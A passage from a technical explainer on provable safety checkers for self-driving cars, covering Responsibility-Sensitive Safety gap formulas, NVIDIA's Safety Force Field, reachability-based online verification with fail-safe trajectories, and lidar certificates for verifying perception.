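1. In the response time, the rear car covers 30 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 15.4 m and reaches 31.5 m/s.
2. It needs 31.5² / (2 × 4) = 124.0 m to stop.
3. The front car needs 30² / (2 × 8) = 56.3 m.
4. The required gap is 15.4 + 124.0 − 56.3, or about 83 m.

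If the engineers credit the rear car with braking at 8 m/s², step 2 gives 62.0 m and the required gap falls to about 21 m. The other assumptions matter too:

| Assumption changed | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 83 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| Response time is 0.8 s | 100 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 5 m/s² | 49 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 139 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness. A high b_max covers more of what real drivers might do, but it makes the car very defensive. With no limit on b_max, the rear car has to treat every moving car ahead as if it were parked. They argue that regulators should set the values, since setting them means deciding what drivers may expect of one another.

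### The proper response and the proof

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is below d_min. The rear car must then make the proper response. During the response time it may accelerate at no more than a, and afterwards it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must not set off while the situation remains dangerous. The front car only has to avoid braking harder than b_max.

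The proof that a complying car never hits the car ahead is by induction. The gap must fall below d_min before it can reach zero. When it falls below d_min, it is just large enough for the proper response to stop the rear car behind the front one. The response therefore ends without a collision, either with a safe gap or with the rear car stopped until the gap is safe. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes dangerous.

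A similar rule covers sideways movement. The gap must be large enough for both cars to accelerate towards each other during the response time, then stop their sideways motion and leave a small margin between them. For example, with a response time of 0.5 s, sideways acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², and a margin of 0.1 m, two cars that both hold their line need 0.6 m between them. If one is drifting towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 2.1 m.

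Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so under RSS a situation is dangerous only when both gaps are unsafe. The proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthwise, so a car that drifts towards its neighbour must stop drifting. Cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so the one behind must brake when the gap ahead becomes unsafe.

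When many vehicles are nearby, the checker computes the limit each one places on the car's acceleration and applies the strictest. These limits never conflict, because RSS does not require a car to speed up for a tailgater. If it did, a car between a tailgater and a braking lorry might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the RSS rules to junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users, and conclude that no collisions can occur if everyone complies, a result they call "utopia". The earlier proof for the switching rule has the same form, but its premises concerned the engineers' own vehicle, which they could measure and test. The RSS result also requires every other road user to comply.

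### What IEEE 2846 settles

For a set of driving scenarios, IEEE 2846-2022, a standard issued in April 2022, defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider when they build a safety model. A standard of this kind can require the rear car to allow for the front car braking, while the developer still chooses b_max in the RSS formula. In principle, two carmakers could consider the same behaviour and arrive at gaps as different as 83 m and 21 m.

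IEEE's working group on automated vehicle behaviour excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025 (IEEE, 2025), recommends ways to find and validate values for the assumptions about other road users.

The 2022 edition of IEEE 2846 is still current. IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, which it describes as adding scenarios and road users, but the working group still listed it as pending publication in July 2026.

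### Wet roads and unequal brakes

The formula needs the braking ability of both cars, and a checker knows neither exactly. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists some of the reasons. Tyres wear, brakes overheat, and a downhill slope or a bend uses some of the available grip. The front car may also have better tyres than its maker fitted, or may stop abruptly because it hits a fallen boulder. In snow, it may brake on a cleared track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

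They calculated the required gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s. Braking is in units of g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s²:

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 g or more | up to 0.3 g | 1.4 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 0.6 to 0.7 g | 26.9 m |
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 1 g or more | 727.2 m |

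People would not accept a car that always kept the last of these gaps. Koopman and colleagues therefore divide the car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or an icy hill. Engineers prove the rule separately for each region, using the worst case within it, and the car selects the region that matches its surroundings. In near-freezing weather, for example, it would switch to a cautious region before crossing a bridge, even if it had not detected ice.

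This keeps the proofs intact, but the choice of region remains uncertain. If the car selects "dry" on a wet road, the proof for the dry region does not apply. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may look like "shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it puts the uncertainty where engineers can manage it. The car may also need to test its brakes occasionally to learn how much grip it has. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded the study and employed Weast.

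Koopman and colleagues also found a case that the original formula misses. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² but the front car at only 4 m/s². With the response time and acceleration used earlier, the formula gives a gap of zero because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point. But the rear car closes in during its response time and is still faster than the front car when it starts braking, so it needs a gap of about 2.4 m to avoid hitting the front car before stopping. The original proof assumed that the front car could brake harder than the rear one. They supply a corrected formula for cases where the rear car brakes harder.

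Engineers can also estimate the values from recorded traffic. To reduce excessive caution, *SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts the movements of other vehicles, uses a response time of 0.8 s on highways and infers acceleration and braking limits from vehicles' past trajectories. This is reasonable for forecasting, but recordings mostly contain ordinary driving, and a checker must account for how hard a car might brake in an emergency. Suppose the recorded drivers never braked harder than 5 m/s², so the checker accepts the 49 m gap from the first table. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 16 m/s (59 km/h).

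Longer response times also increase the gap, by between 5 and 6 m for each extra tenth of a second in the 83 m example. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to driving software that runs outside the vehicle.

### Cut-ins and dense traffic

In the proof, the gap shrinks gradually and the car behind starts to respond as the gap becomes unsafe. A driver who cuts in can make the gap unsafe immediately. Under RSS that driver is responsible, but the car behind must still respond. Suppose a car cuts in 30 m ahead at 30 m/s and holds its speed. Under the assumptions that give the 83 m gap, the car behind must brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.6 s, which slows it to about 85 km/h. Under the assumptions that give the 21 m gap, 30 m is safe and the checker does not intervene. If the driver who cut in then brakes at 8 m/s²,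 the 83 m assumptions imply a crash.

Large gaps also invite more cut-ins and reduce a lane's capacity. If every car is 5 m long and travels at 30 m/s, a lane with 83 m gaps carries about 1,200 cars an hour, compared with about 4,100 with 21 m gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warned that an overly defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic, and they made usefulness one of their three design goals. RSS can meet this goal only if its parameters are not too conservative. Some extensions make RSS even more cautious. One of these, RSS+, may make a car over-conservative, according to *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which describes a motion planner built on another extension.

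Even in very slow traffic, at 2 m/s, the assumptions behind the 83 m gap require a gap of about 2.7 m. In a queue with smaller gaps, a driver who wants to change lanes has to edge in diagonally and rely on someone to make room. Under RSS this is dangerous, because neither the lengthwise nor the sideways gap is safe.

### Hidden road users

RSS lets a car assume that hidden road users keep to reasonable speeds, with limits that depend on the place and on who has priority. Without this assumption, a checker would have to allow for a speeding car behind every building, and the car could never pull out of a side road. RSS also lets the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not step out in front of it, so the guarantee does not cover a child who runs out.

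Koopman and colleagues suggest adjusting the car's caution to the circumstances. Treating every parked car as if a child were about to run out from behind it would cause permanent gridlock, but a ball rolling into the street is a good reason to slow to a crawl. This requires judgements of probability, which RSS was meant to keep out of the proof.

The car ahead can also hide a stationary car until it swerves at the last moment. At 30 m/s, even a car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop, and drivers on busy highways often leave a smaller gap. RSS lets the rear car assume that the car ahead has kept its own safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If that assumption is wrong, the rear car may hit the stationary one without being responsible under RSS. The driver who swerved caused the danger but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that such an accident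 may have no clearly responsible party.

### Rule-breakers and the question of blame

Some drivers tailgate, run red lights or look at their phones. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) calls it unrealistic to assume that all drivers will follow RSS exactly, and instead uses the rules to decide who was responsible for an accident. If another road user fails to make the proper response, RSS requires the car to take evasive action if it can do so while still meeting its obligations to everyone else. The car must also brake for a car stuck in the junction, even when its own light is green, if it has enough distance to do so.

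RSS requires a car to respond only once the situation is dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian", and is not responsible if she steps out when it is too close to stop. A careful driver might slow down for a child at the kerb, because the child's injuries would be the same whoever was to blame. RSS permits the doer to slow down but does not require it, so a developer who cares about injuries as well as blame needs additional rules.

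For a running pedestrian, they assume a speed of 10 km/h, a response time of 0.5 s, and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², and state that cars should not enter her path within roughly 15 m. The stopping-distance calculation gives only about 5 m with those values, so the safe distance depends on the calculation as well as the rule.

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays each simulated collision with a reference driver model in place of the automated car. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the paper attributes it to the automated system. This is a stricter test than asking whether the automated car broke a rule. The main reference is a model linked to UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. It was chosen over RSS because it brakes by degrees, as human drivers do, while RSS switches between safe and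 unsafe. The paper also uses RSS and a Japanese driver model to check whether the attribution depends on the choice of reference.

### Proofs for a complete design

The original RSS proofs are on paper and cover the rules, so engineers could still introduce errors when they write the software. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof of the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. The proof shows that cars following the model do not collide. The researchers then translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and used monitors derived from the model to check whether simulated cars behaved as it predicts. The proof does not cover sideways movement.

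Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, model the doer, checker and fallback together. In their scenario, a car must pull over to a set point on the hard shoulder, past three other vehicles. Ordinary RSS is not enough, because a car that only keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead may never get out of its lane. They use an extension, goal-aware RSS, which splits the manoeuvre into four stages: preparing to merge, two lane changes and the final stop. It finds the conditions for starting each stage by working backwards from the last one.

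Event-B is a method for building a model in layers and proving that each layer respects the one above. Kobayashi and colleagues used three layers:

1. The first describes only the car's position and speed, and requires that it can always still stop at the target.
2. The second separates the doer, the checker and the fallback, and adds the takeover condition.
3. The third specifies how long the fallback cruises and brakes.

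The takeover condition came from an attempt to complete the proof for the second layer. The doer may keep control only if the car could accelerate at its maximum for two more control cycles and still stop in time. The first cycle covers the command the checker is accepting now, and the second covers the next command. As in the earlier braking example, the fallback therefore takes over before the remaining distance shrinks to the braking distance.

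The proof assumes that the other vehicles keep a constant speed, so it does not cover a driver who brakes during the lane change, even though the RSS distance in the model allows for braking. It also leaves out perception errors, which a later section discusses. Kobayashi and colleagues modelled two stages in detail and outlined the other two. They had to complete every proof by hand because the tool's automatic provers handled real numbers poorly. A carmaker would need many more scenarios than one pull-over, each with its own conditions and proofs.

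### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presents NVIDIA's rival model, which replaces separate rules for following, merging and crossing with a single principle. Every road user has a safety procedure, which for a car means braking firmly while following the road or driving straight ahead. A car's claimed set is the space it could occupy at each moment while braking at least that firmly. When two claimed sets are about to overlap, both road users must carry out their safety procedures or do something at least as good.

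The proof relies on the fact that a claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure. If everyone starts the procedure before any sets overlap, the sets never overlap, so the vehicles cannot collide. A car being followed does not have to brake, because braking would not reduce the overlap.

For one car following another, the result is the same as in RSS with a response time of zero, or about 56 m in the example with the 83 m gap. Nistér and colleagues prefer to let each road user account for its own delay. NVIDIA's implementation adds margins for reaction time and for delays and errors elsewhere in the software. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field* developer documentation describes a module that takes in perceived obstacles and the car's own motion and converts predicted collisions into limits on the car's commands, much like the filters described earlier.

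Safety Force Field differs from RSS mainly in dense traffic. It considers lengthwise and sideways movement together, so it can allow a car to edge diagonally into a congested lane. Nistér and colleagues argue that a model cannot allow this if it checks the lengthwise and sideways gaps separately and requires at least one to be safe. Safety Force Field also allows more freedom in emergencies, because a swerve counts as a proper reaction if it reduces the overlap at least as much as braking would.

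Safety Force Field still depends on assumptions about other road users. Nistér and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee safety against everything others might do, only that their car does not contribute to an unsafe situation. The size of the claimed sets depends on the assumed braking limits, as the safe distance does in RSS.

One cautious option for pedestrians who are not paying attention is to assume that they may run in any direction as fast as they can. The car then doesn't need the pedestrian to cooperate, but it must drive more slowly. A car at 10 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² takes 2.5 s to stop, and a person running at 3 m/s covers 7.5 m in that time. The car would therefore have to slow down for anyone within about 7.5 m of the place where it would stop, including people who are only waiting for a bus. Set-based prediction, covered in the next section, reduces the range of movements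 the car must allow for by excluding those that traffic rules forbid.

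## Checking a planned trajectory against all permitted traffic behaviour

Online verification checks the doer's whole planned trajectory, whereas a distance rule compares the car with one road user at a time. While the car drives, the checker computes every place that other road users could physically and legally reach. The car may follow the trajectory only if it avoids all those places and ends somewhere safe.

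Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich has worked on this approach for more than a decade. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated an early version in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. Such a checker easily becomes too strict. The further ahead it predicts, the more places other road users could have reached, until the car has no trajectory that avoids them all.

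In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff verify only a short first part of the doer's trajectory and attach an emergency manoeuvre to it, called the fail-safe trajectory.

### Where the others could be

Althoff's group uses the term set-based prediction for computing the positions a road user could occupy. The computation starts from the road user's measured position and speed, allows for measurement error, and applies limits such as the highest acceleration for that type of road user.

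Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s on a road with a 50 km/h limit, and can accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s², the value Pek and Althoff used in their track tests. After one second it will be between 7.5 and 12.4 m further on. After three seconds it could be anywhere from 10 m further on, if it braked to a stop, to 40 m, so the checker has to treat that whole 30 m stretch as occupied.

Traffic law then removes part of the region. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) gives several examples. A driver following the checked car in the same lane must keep a safe distance, so the driver's region ends just behind it. Pedestrians may not step out in front of passing vehicles, so their region normally excludes the road. Pek also adds phantom road users at the edge of the car's field of view to allow for what the sensors cannot see.

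### One planning cycle

In each cycle, the car's computers go through these steps:

1. The doer proposes a trajectory. It may plan for what the others will most likely do.
2. The checker predicts the regions that the others could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
3. It computes the states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely, in other words the recoverable set for the traffic at this moment. The car must be far enough behind the vehicle ahead either to stop or to swerve into a free lane.
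4. It finds the last point on the doer's trajectory that still lies in this set.
5. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids every predicted region. The trajectory must end at a standstill in a safe place, or in following another vehicle at a safe distance.
6. If this succeeds before the next cycle begins, the car stores the first part of the doer's trajectory together with the fail-safe one. Otherwise it keeps the pair from the previous cycle and continues along it.

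As in Black-Box Simplex, the car therefore always has a verified plan stored, starting with the plan to stay parked. Here the backup must also remain safe as other road users move. It does because the prediction covers everything they could legally do until the fail-safe trajectory ends, including braking hard a second after the check.

The choice of end states also prevents some of the bad stops described earlier. At a junction, Pek's checker accepts only fail-safe trajectories that stop the car before or beyond the crossing area.

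The car also follows the stored pair if the safety computer fails, so Pek argues that this computer does not need highly redundant hardware. The memory, the brakes and the controller that keeps the car on the stored path must still work.

### Finding the fail-safe trajectory in time

Planning a path around moving obstacles is usually a hard optimisation problem, because a solver can settle on a poor solution when a better one exists. Pek and Althoff split it into two convex problems, in which any solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall. Their planner first chooses the car's speed over time so that the car stays behind the region ahead. It then fixes these speeds and chooses the sideways movement, using three circles to represent the car's outline.

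The method tries braking alone first. If braking cannot avoid every region that other traffic might occupy, the method calculates how much sideways acceleration a lane change needs and limits braking to the remaining grip. For example, if the tyres can deliver 8 m/s² in total and the swerve takes 4.8 m/s², √(8² − 4.8²) = 6.4 m/s² is left for braking.

A checker that considers swerving as well as braking can leave the doer in control for longer, provided that the next lane is free and the road is dry enough for the swerve. With the limits from the track tests (4 m/s² for braking, 8 m/s² sideways and a reaction time of 0.3 s), a car at 13.9 m/s needs about 28 m to stop before a stationary obstacle but only about 17 m to move one lane over.

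Because of the split, the two solutions may not combine into a path the car can drive when braking and steering depend closely on each other. The planner therefore keeps to simple evasive manoeuvres, and the car relies on the stored plan if none works.

### Track tests and recorded city traffic

In August 2018, Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series on a closed test site, and the car stayed safe in all of them. The obstacles were foam dummies, and all moving vehicles were simulated in the car's world model. In one test, the doer was a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. It accelerated the BMW to about 10 m/s without reacting to a foam car in its lane, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the BMW in front of the dummy. In another test, a simulated car cut in from about 45 m ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

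The checks took between 13 and 26 milliseconds in the three track scenarios that Pek and Althoff describe in detail. As in the racing-car tests, these times were observed and are not proven maximums.

Pek and colleagues presented the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. The publisher's press release, *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm*, describes a framework that always calculates an accident-free trajectory, "provided other road users drive legally". Pek's dissertation reports tests on traffic recorded in the Munich area, including a left turn across a junction, a lane change and a pedestrian who crossed while looking at his phone.

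In the lane change, the car never needed its fail-safe trajectory, which would have returned it to its original lane. At the junction, the checker held the car back until a cyclist had passed, then let it turn ahead of the oncoming traffic.

Pek repeated the junction and pedestrian scenes with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users. The checker prevented collisions whichever planner was used. With the planner that ignored others, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² at the junction and stood still for less than 2 seconds. In the pedestrian scene, it alternated between the doer's plan and the fail-safe one and averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s it averaged with a planner that took others into account.

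Frequent interventions therefore need not slow a trip, at least in one scene of about ten seconds. Recorded road users also cannot react to a car that behaves differently from the one that filmed them. A real driver behind a car that kept braking and accelerating might have responded badly.

### How often the checker rejected a plan

To measure how conservative the method is, Pek and Althoff recorded a human driver on four trips between two BMW sites in and near Munich, in afternoon commuter traffic in March 2019. They ran the checker on the data afterwards, using the driver's current input, held constant for six seconds, as the doer's plan.

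They analysed the drive with the most rejections. In 21 minutes, the checker made 6,157 attempts and failed to verify 101 of them, or 1.64%. At the rate of 4.7 checks a second, that is about 21 seconds of driving. Pek and Althoff examined each case by hand:

| Reason for the rejection | Checks | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | justified |
| High uncertainty in the world model | 18 | justified |
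| Pedestrian stepped into the lane | 3 | justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | needless |
| Solver found no trajectory although one existed | 14 | needless |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped road | 7 | needless |

By this count, 54 of the 101 rejections (53%) were needless interventions. Counting the 18 uncertain cases as needless too would raise the share to 71%, but that classification is debatable because poor sensor data justify caution even when the road is clear.

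Most of the needless rejections have a clear remedy. The checker had no right-of-way rules, so its predictions included the possibility that oncoming drivers could turn across the car's path. All seven rejections in the last row came from one vehicle that pulled into a car park, where it was off the map and the prediction let it drive anywhere. Pek could not find out why the solver had failed.

Pek and Althoff conclude that the method is not overly conservative and that passengers would not immediately notice even the longest needless intervention. That intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car from 49 to 32 km/h, an average deceleration of 2.7 m/s². Passengers would probably notice such braking, and a driver close behind certainly would.

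The study also cannot show how often the checker would miss a hazard. Pek counts no missed hazards because every accepted plan met the legal specification, so a danger outside the specification would not appear in the figures. The results are also based on a human driver's inputs held constant for six seconds, and a learned doer might plan better or worse.

Pek also had 31 people try an adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, with and without the checker, in five hazardous motorway scenarios. They reported feeling significantly safer with the checker in four scenarios and significantly more comfortable in three. The checker had an advantage in this comparison because the cruise control alone ignored vehicles cutting in.

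### When someone breaks the assumed law

Pek told Inverse that the car is "100 percent safe against legal safety", which means safe as long as everyone else drives or walks legally. The guarantee does not cover a driver who deliberately steers into oncoming traffic. Pek and Althoff see a legal benefit even then, because the stored calculations can show that someone else broke the rules.

The prediction can be widened for an individual who misbehaves. In the scene with the distracted pedestrian, Pek lifted the rule against crossing for him while he was still on the pavement, so his predicted region included the road. In the next planning step, the checker could not verify the doer's new plan, which would have hit him, and the fail-safe trajectory slowed the car. The car accelerated again once he had crossed.

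If the checker lifts the rule only when the man steps off the kerb, there may be no time to find a new fail-safe trajectory. The stored one was verified against a region that excluded the road, so the proof does not cover a man in the road. Pek suggests that a separate predictive module could decide when to lift a rule. That module would have to recognise inattention from a person's behaviour, and engineers would probably use a learned component for this. If it decided too late, the checker would miss the hazard.

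Physical limits can also be wrong. The track tests assumed that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s, a brisk walk. A child running at 3 m/s would leave the predicted region even if the prediction allowed for pedestrians crossing.

### Compared with a distance rule

In ordinary following, the two approaches give similar results. For the two cars at 30 m/s, RSS requires 83 m and Pek and Althoff's formula requires about 71 m. The formula's distance is shorter because it assumes that the rear car holds its speed during the reaction time instead of accelerating.

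Online verification and distance rules differ more at junctions and during lane changes. Online verification uses one procedure for every road layout on the map and checks braking and steering against all road users together. It can approve a lane change because the car can return to its original lane, whereas a distance rule checks the gaps between vehicles. It also accounts for legal cut-ins before they happen. But it needs an accurate map and a formal version of the local traffic rules, and every missing rule makes the car more hesitant.

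Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other drivers to follow common-sense rules. Their own guarantee has a similar condition, but its rules come from traffic law and are written formally, so an authority could inspect and change them.

The distance rule needs far less computation than checking all permitted behaviour, with one short formula per road user and direction. In the commuter drives, prediction took 20 milliseconds on average and the fail-safe planner 16. The computing load also grows with the number of road users. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff therefore start with a coarse model that gives a quick, overcautious answer, and refine it while computing time remains.

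A checker that contains a map, a prediction and an optimiser is also much harder to verify than a formula. The optimiser's failures in the commuter study were harmless, since the car would have kept its stored plan. But it would be dangerous if the optimiser wrongly reported a trajectory as safe, so engineers would want to check each result against the predicted regions with a simple, separate test.

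### Planning for more than one outcome

The fail-safe trajectory does not influence the doer, which plans for the most likely future and may drive up to the last point from which an escape exists. Contingency planning accounts for alternative futures in the plan itself. In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a contingency as an event whose form engineers know in advance but whose timing they do not, such as a sensor failure or an aggressive merge. They distinguish reactive methods, which respond once the event is evident, from proactive ones, which prepare for several outcomes before it is clear which will occur.

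A proactive planner computes a tree of trajectories. All branches share the same first stretch, because it is not yet clear which outcome will occur, and they separate when this is expected to become clear.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 40 m from a point where another driver may turn across its path, and the car will know in one second whether the driver is turning. If it holds its speed and the driver turns, it must then brake at 4.5 m/s² to stop in time. If it slows at 1 m/s² during that second, it can stop by braking at about 3.8 m/s². If the driver waits, slowing has reduced the car's speed by 1 m/s. A proactive planner trades off this small loss of speed against the harder braking, while a reactive planner holds speed until the other driver commits to turning.

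Many of these planners depend on probabilities. The review describes treating a cut-in as certain once its estimated probability passes a threshold such as 95%, then switching to a reactive method. Any guarantee then holds only if the estimates are reliable. Set-based prediction avoids this dependence by covering every legal outcome, however unlikely, but the regions it predicts are larger.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues find that developers mostly handle faults inside the car reactively, and increasingly handle uncertain behaviour by other road users proactively. Formal guarantees are common for physical hazards, while the evidence for unfamiliar objects and situations is mainly experimental. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, with a proactive planner as the doer and a reactive filter as the checker, and call for standard benchmarks to compare such systems.

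## When the checker shares the driving function's perception

Distance rules and set-based prediction both start from a list of road users with their positions and speeds. If perception leaves a stopped lorry off that list, the distance rule does not check the gap to it and the prediction contains no region for it. The checker then approves a command that drives the vehicle into the lorry, although the checker's code is correct and its proof is valid.

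Smaller perception errors can also cause a collision. In the earlier braking example, a car at 15 m/s needed a gap of 27.0 m. If perception places the lorry 5 m farther away than it is, the checker accepts the doer's command at a true gap of 22.0 m, and the car hits the lorry at about 28 km/h.

*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes under automated control with published investigation reports. In three of them, the software did not detect an obstacle in the car's path: a lorry, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushion in front of a barrier). In the fourth, the Tempe crash covered two sections later, it ignored a pedestrian whose classification kept changing. These failures did not necessarily cause the crashes, but a checker that used the same object list would probably not have intervened in any of them.

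### Why simple sensing is not enough

The obvious remedy is to give the checker its own, simpler perception. On the rover that Nesti and colleagues built, the checker and fallback use only lidar, while the neural network uses the camera. The checker's software reduces the lidar point cloud to the distances straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. Engineers can verify software this simple, and it suits a small rover. On a city street, three distances are not enough to determine whether a parked van leaves room to pass or whether a cyclist is about to cross.

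Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, name three properties that a checker needs:

- It must be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing.
- It must be tolerant, which means that it intervenes only when the doer's action would be a safety risk.
- It must be sensitive, which means that it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions instead of only making them less severe.

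They argue that a conventional checker cannot be tolerant, sensitive and verifiable at once. Tolerance and sensitivity are each easy to achieve alone, but achieving both takes good perception, which on a road usually means neural networks. Engineers cannot verify these networks the way they verify a distance formula, partly because nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

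Snow makes even a lidar-based checker hard to design, because the laser reflects off snowflakes. A checker that brakes only when at least 10% of the lidar points are too close will miss a motorcycle that covers fewer of them, but one that brakes for a handful of close points will stop the car for snow on an empty road. An algorithm that separates snowflakes from obstacles would solve this, but engineers would have to verify that algorithm too.

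By this analysis, a checker that applies RSS to the car's full perception can be tolerant and sensitive but is unlikely to be verifiable. Jackson and colleagues support the general claim with examples rather than a proof, so a sufficiently good simple detector would weaken it.

### Certificates

Their answer relies on the fact that checking a result is often much easier than finding it, as in Sha's sorting example. Because a steering command cannot be checked on its own, the doer has to supply evidence with it, in a package called a certificate:

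1. The lidar unit signs its readings cryptographically, so the doer can choose among them but cannot alter or invent any.
2. The doer interprets the scene with any software, including neural networks, and proposes an action.
3. It assembles a certificate from the action, the signed readings that support it and, if needed, an interpretation such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.
4. The checker tests the certificate against fixed rules. If it passes, the action goes ahead. If not, the checker blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

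Suppose the doer wants to continue along its lane while it is snowing. Every lidar reading is direct evidence of a clear line from the sensor to the point where the beam was reflected. The doer removes the points it takes for snowflakes and submits the rest, and the checker applies three tests:

- **Distance:** no point is closer than the car's stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points extend across the whole width and height of the space that the car needs.
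- **Density:** neighbouring points are no farther apart than a set limit.

If the points in a row are at most 10 cm apart and the rows are at most 20 cm apart, any obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider than 10 cm and taller than 20 cm would block at least one beam. If no beam is blocked within that distance, there is no such obstacle.

The density test also protects against mistakes in identifying snow. If the doer takes a fallen branch for snow and removes its points, this leaves a hole and the certificate fails. If it leaves the points in, the distance test fails. Such mistakes can cause a needless intervention, but they cannot hide an obstacle larger than the permitted gaps.

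### The model-car trial

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale racing car with a 16-beam lidar. They dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, and the checker accepted certificates when the way ahead was clear. They then altered the doer so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles, and used plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The checker rejected the resulting certificates. They reported no error rate for these demonstrations. The checker assumed that the car was always at top speed, because the car could not measure its speed accurately enough.

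The checker has 32 lines of code and the doer's side has 2,162. Only 98 of the doer's lines build the certificate, and the rest belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the ratio depends heavily on whether the libraries are counted. The checker's small size still matters because verification is slow. Jackson and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that took 25 to 30 person-years to verify.

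They proved the checker's code correct by hand and used Z3, an automated solver, to show that the three tests imply the safety property for up to 100 lidar points. An early version of the checker sorted the points itself. Moving the sorting to the doer made the proof nearly trivial and removed the need to trust Python's sorting function.

### What a certificate cannot cover

The lidar certificate describes only an obstacle's size and shape. A paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same hole in the certificate, so the checker treats them alike. A tall, thin pole may fit between the beams. Thin horizontal obstacles are even harder to detect, because the lidar scans at fixed heights and the doer cannot get more rows at a distance.

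The certificate also covers only the space ahead at one moment, so it leaves out a car about to cross from a side road. Jackson and colleagues suggest building RSS rules into certificates for such cases. The lane's position needs a separate certificate based on camera images. They built and tested one but have not verified it.

If a bug stops the doer from assembling a good certificate, the checker intervenes even though the road is clear. Intervening is reasonable when stopping is harmless, but not on a motorway. Very heavy snowfall has a similar effect, because too few points remain after filtering.

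Jackson and colleagues also assume that the designers can justify the doer's decisions with a logical argument, which an end-to-end driving network does not provide. For the lidar certificate, a separate program could in principle select the points that support the network's proposed path, since the checker does not depend on how the points are selected. More complex decisions, such as a turn across traffic, would need a kind of certificate that no one can yet write for an end-to-end network.

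### Perception Simplex

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) keep perception in the checker but limit its task to detecting solid obstacles in the vehicle's path. The doer is a complete self-driving system, Baidu's Apollo 5.0 in their tests. If the doer's neural network misses an obstacle, the checker brakes.

The checker doesn't have to know what type each obstacle is if the path avoids all of them. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind another obstacle. The design must strictly limit overestimates of distance, whereas underestimates may cause unnecessary braking but not a collision.

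The detector, an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering, uses geometry instead of learning:

1. A rotating lidar sends out a column of beams in each direction, and the algorithm assumes that the lowest one hits the road.
2. Moving up the column, it calculates the slope of the line between each point and the next. On a flat road the slope is near zero, and on the back of a lorry it is near 90 degrees.
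3. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

Because the lidar's beam angles are known, Bansal and colleagues could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to detect it at each distance. With the lidar layout of Waymo's public dataset, this minimum height was below 0.5 m everywhere within 75 m.

### The conditions of the guarantee

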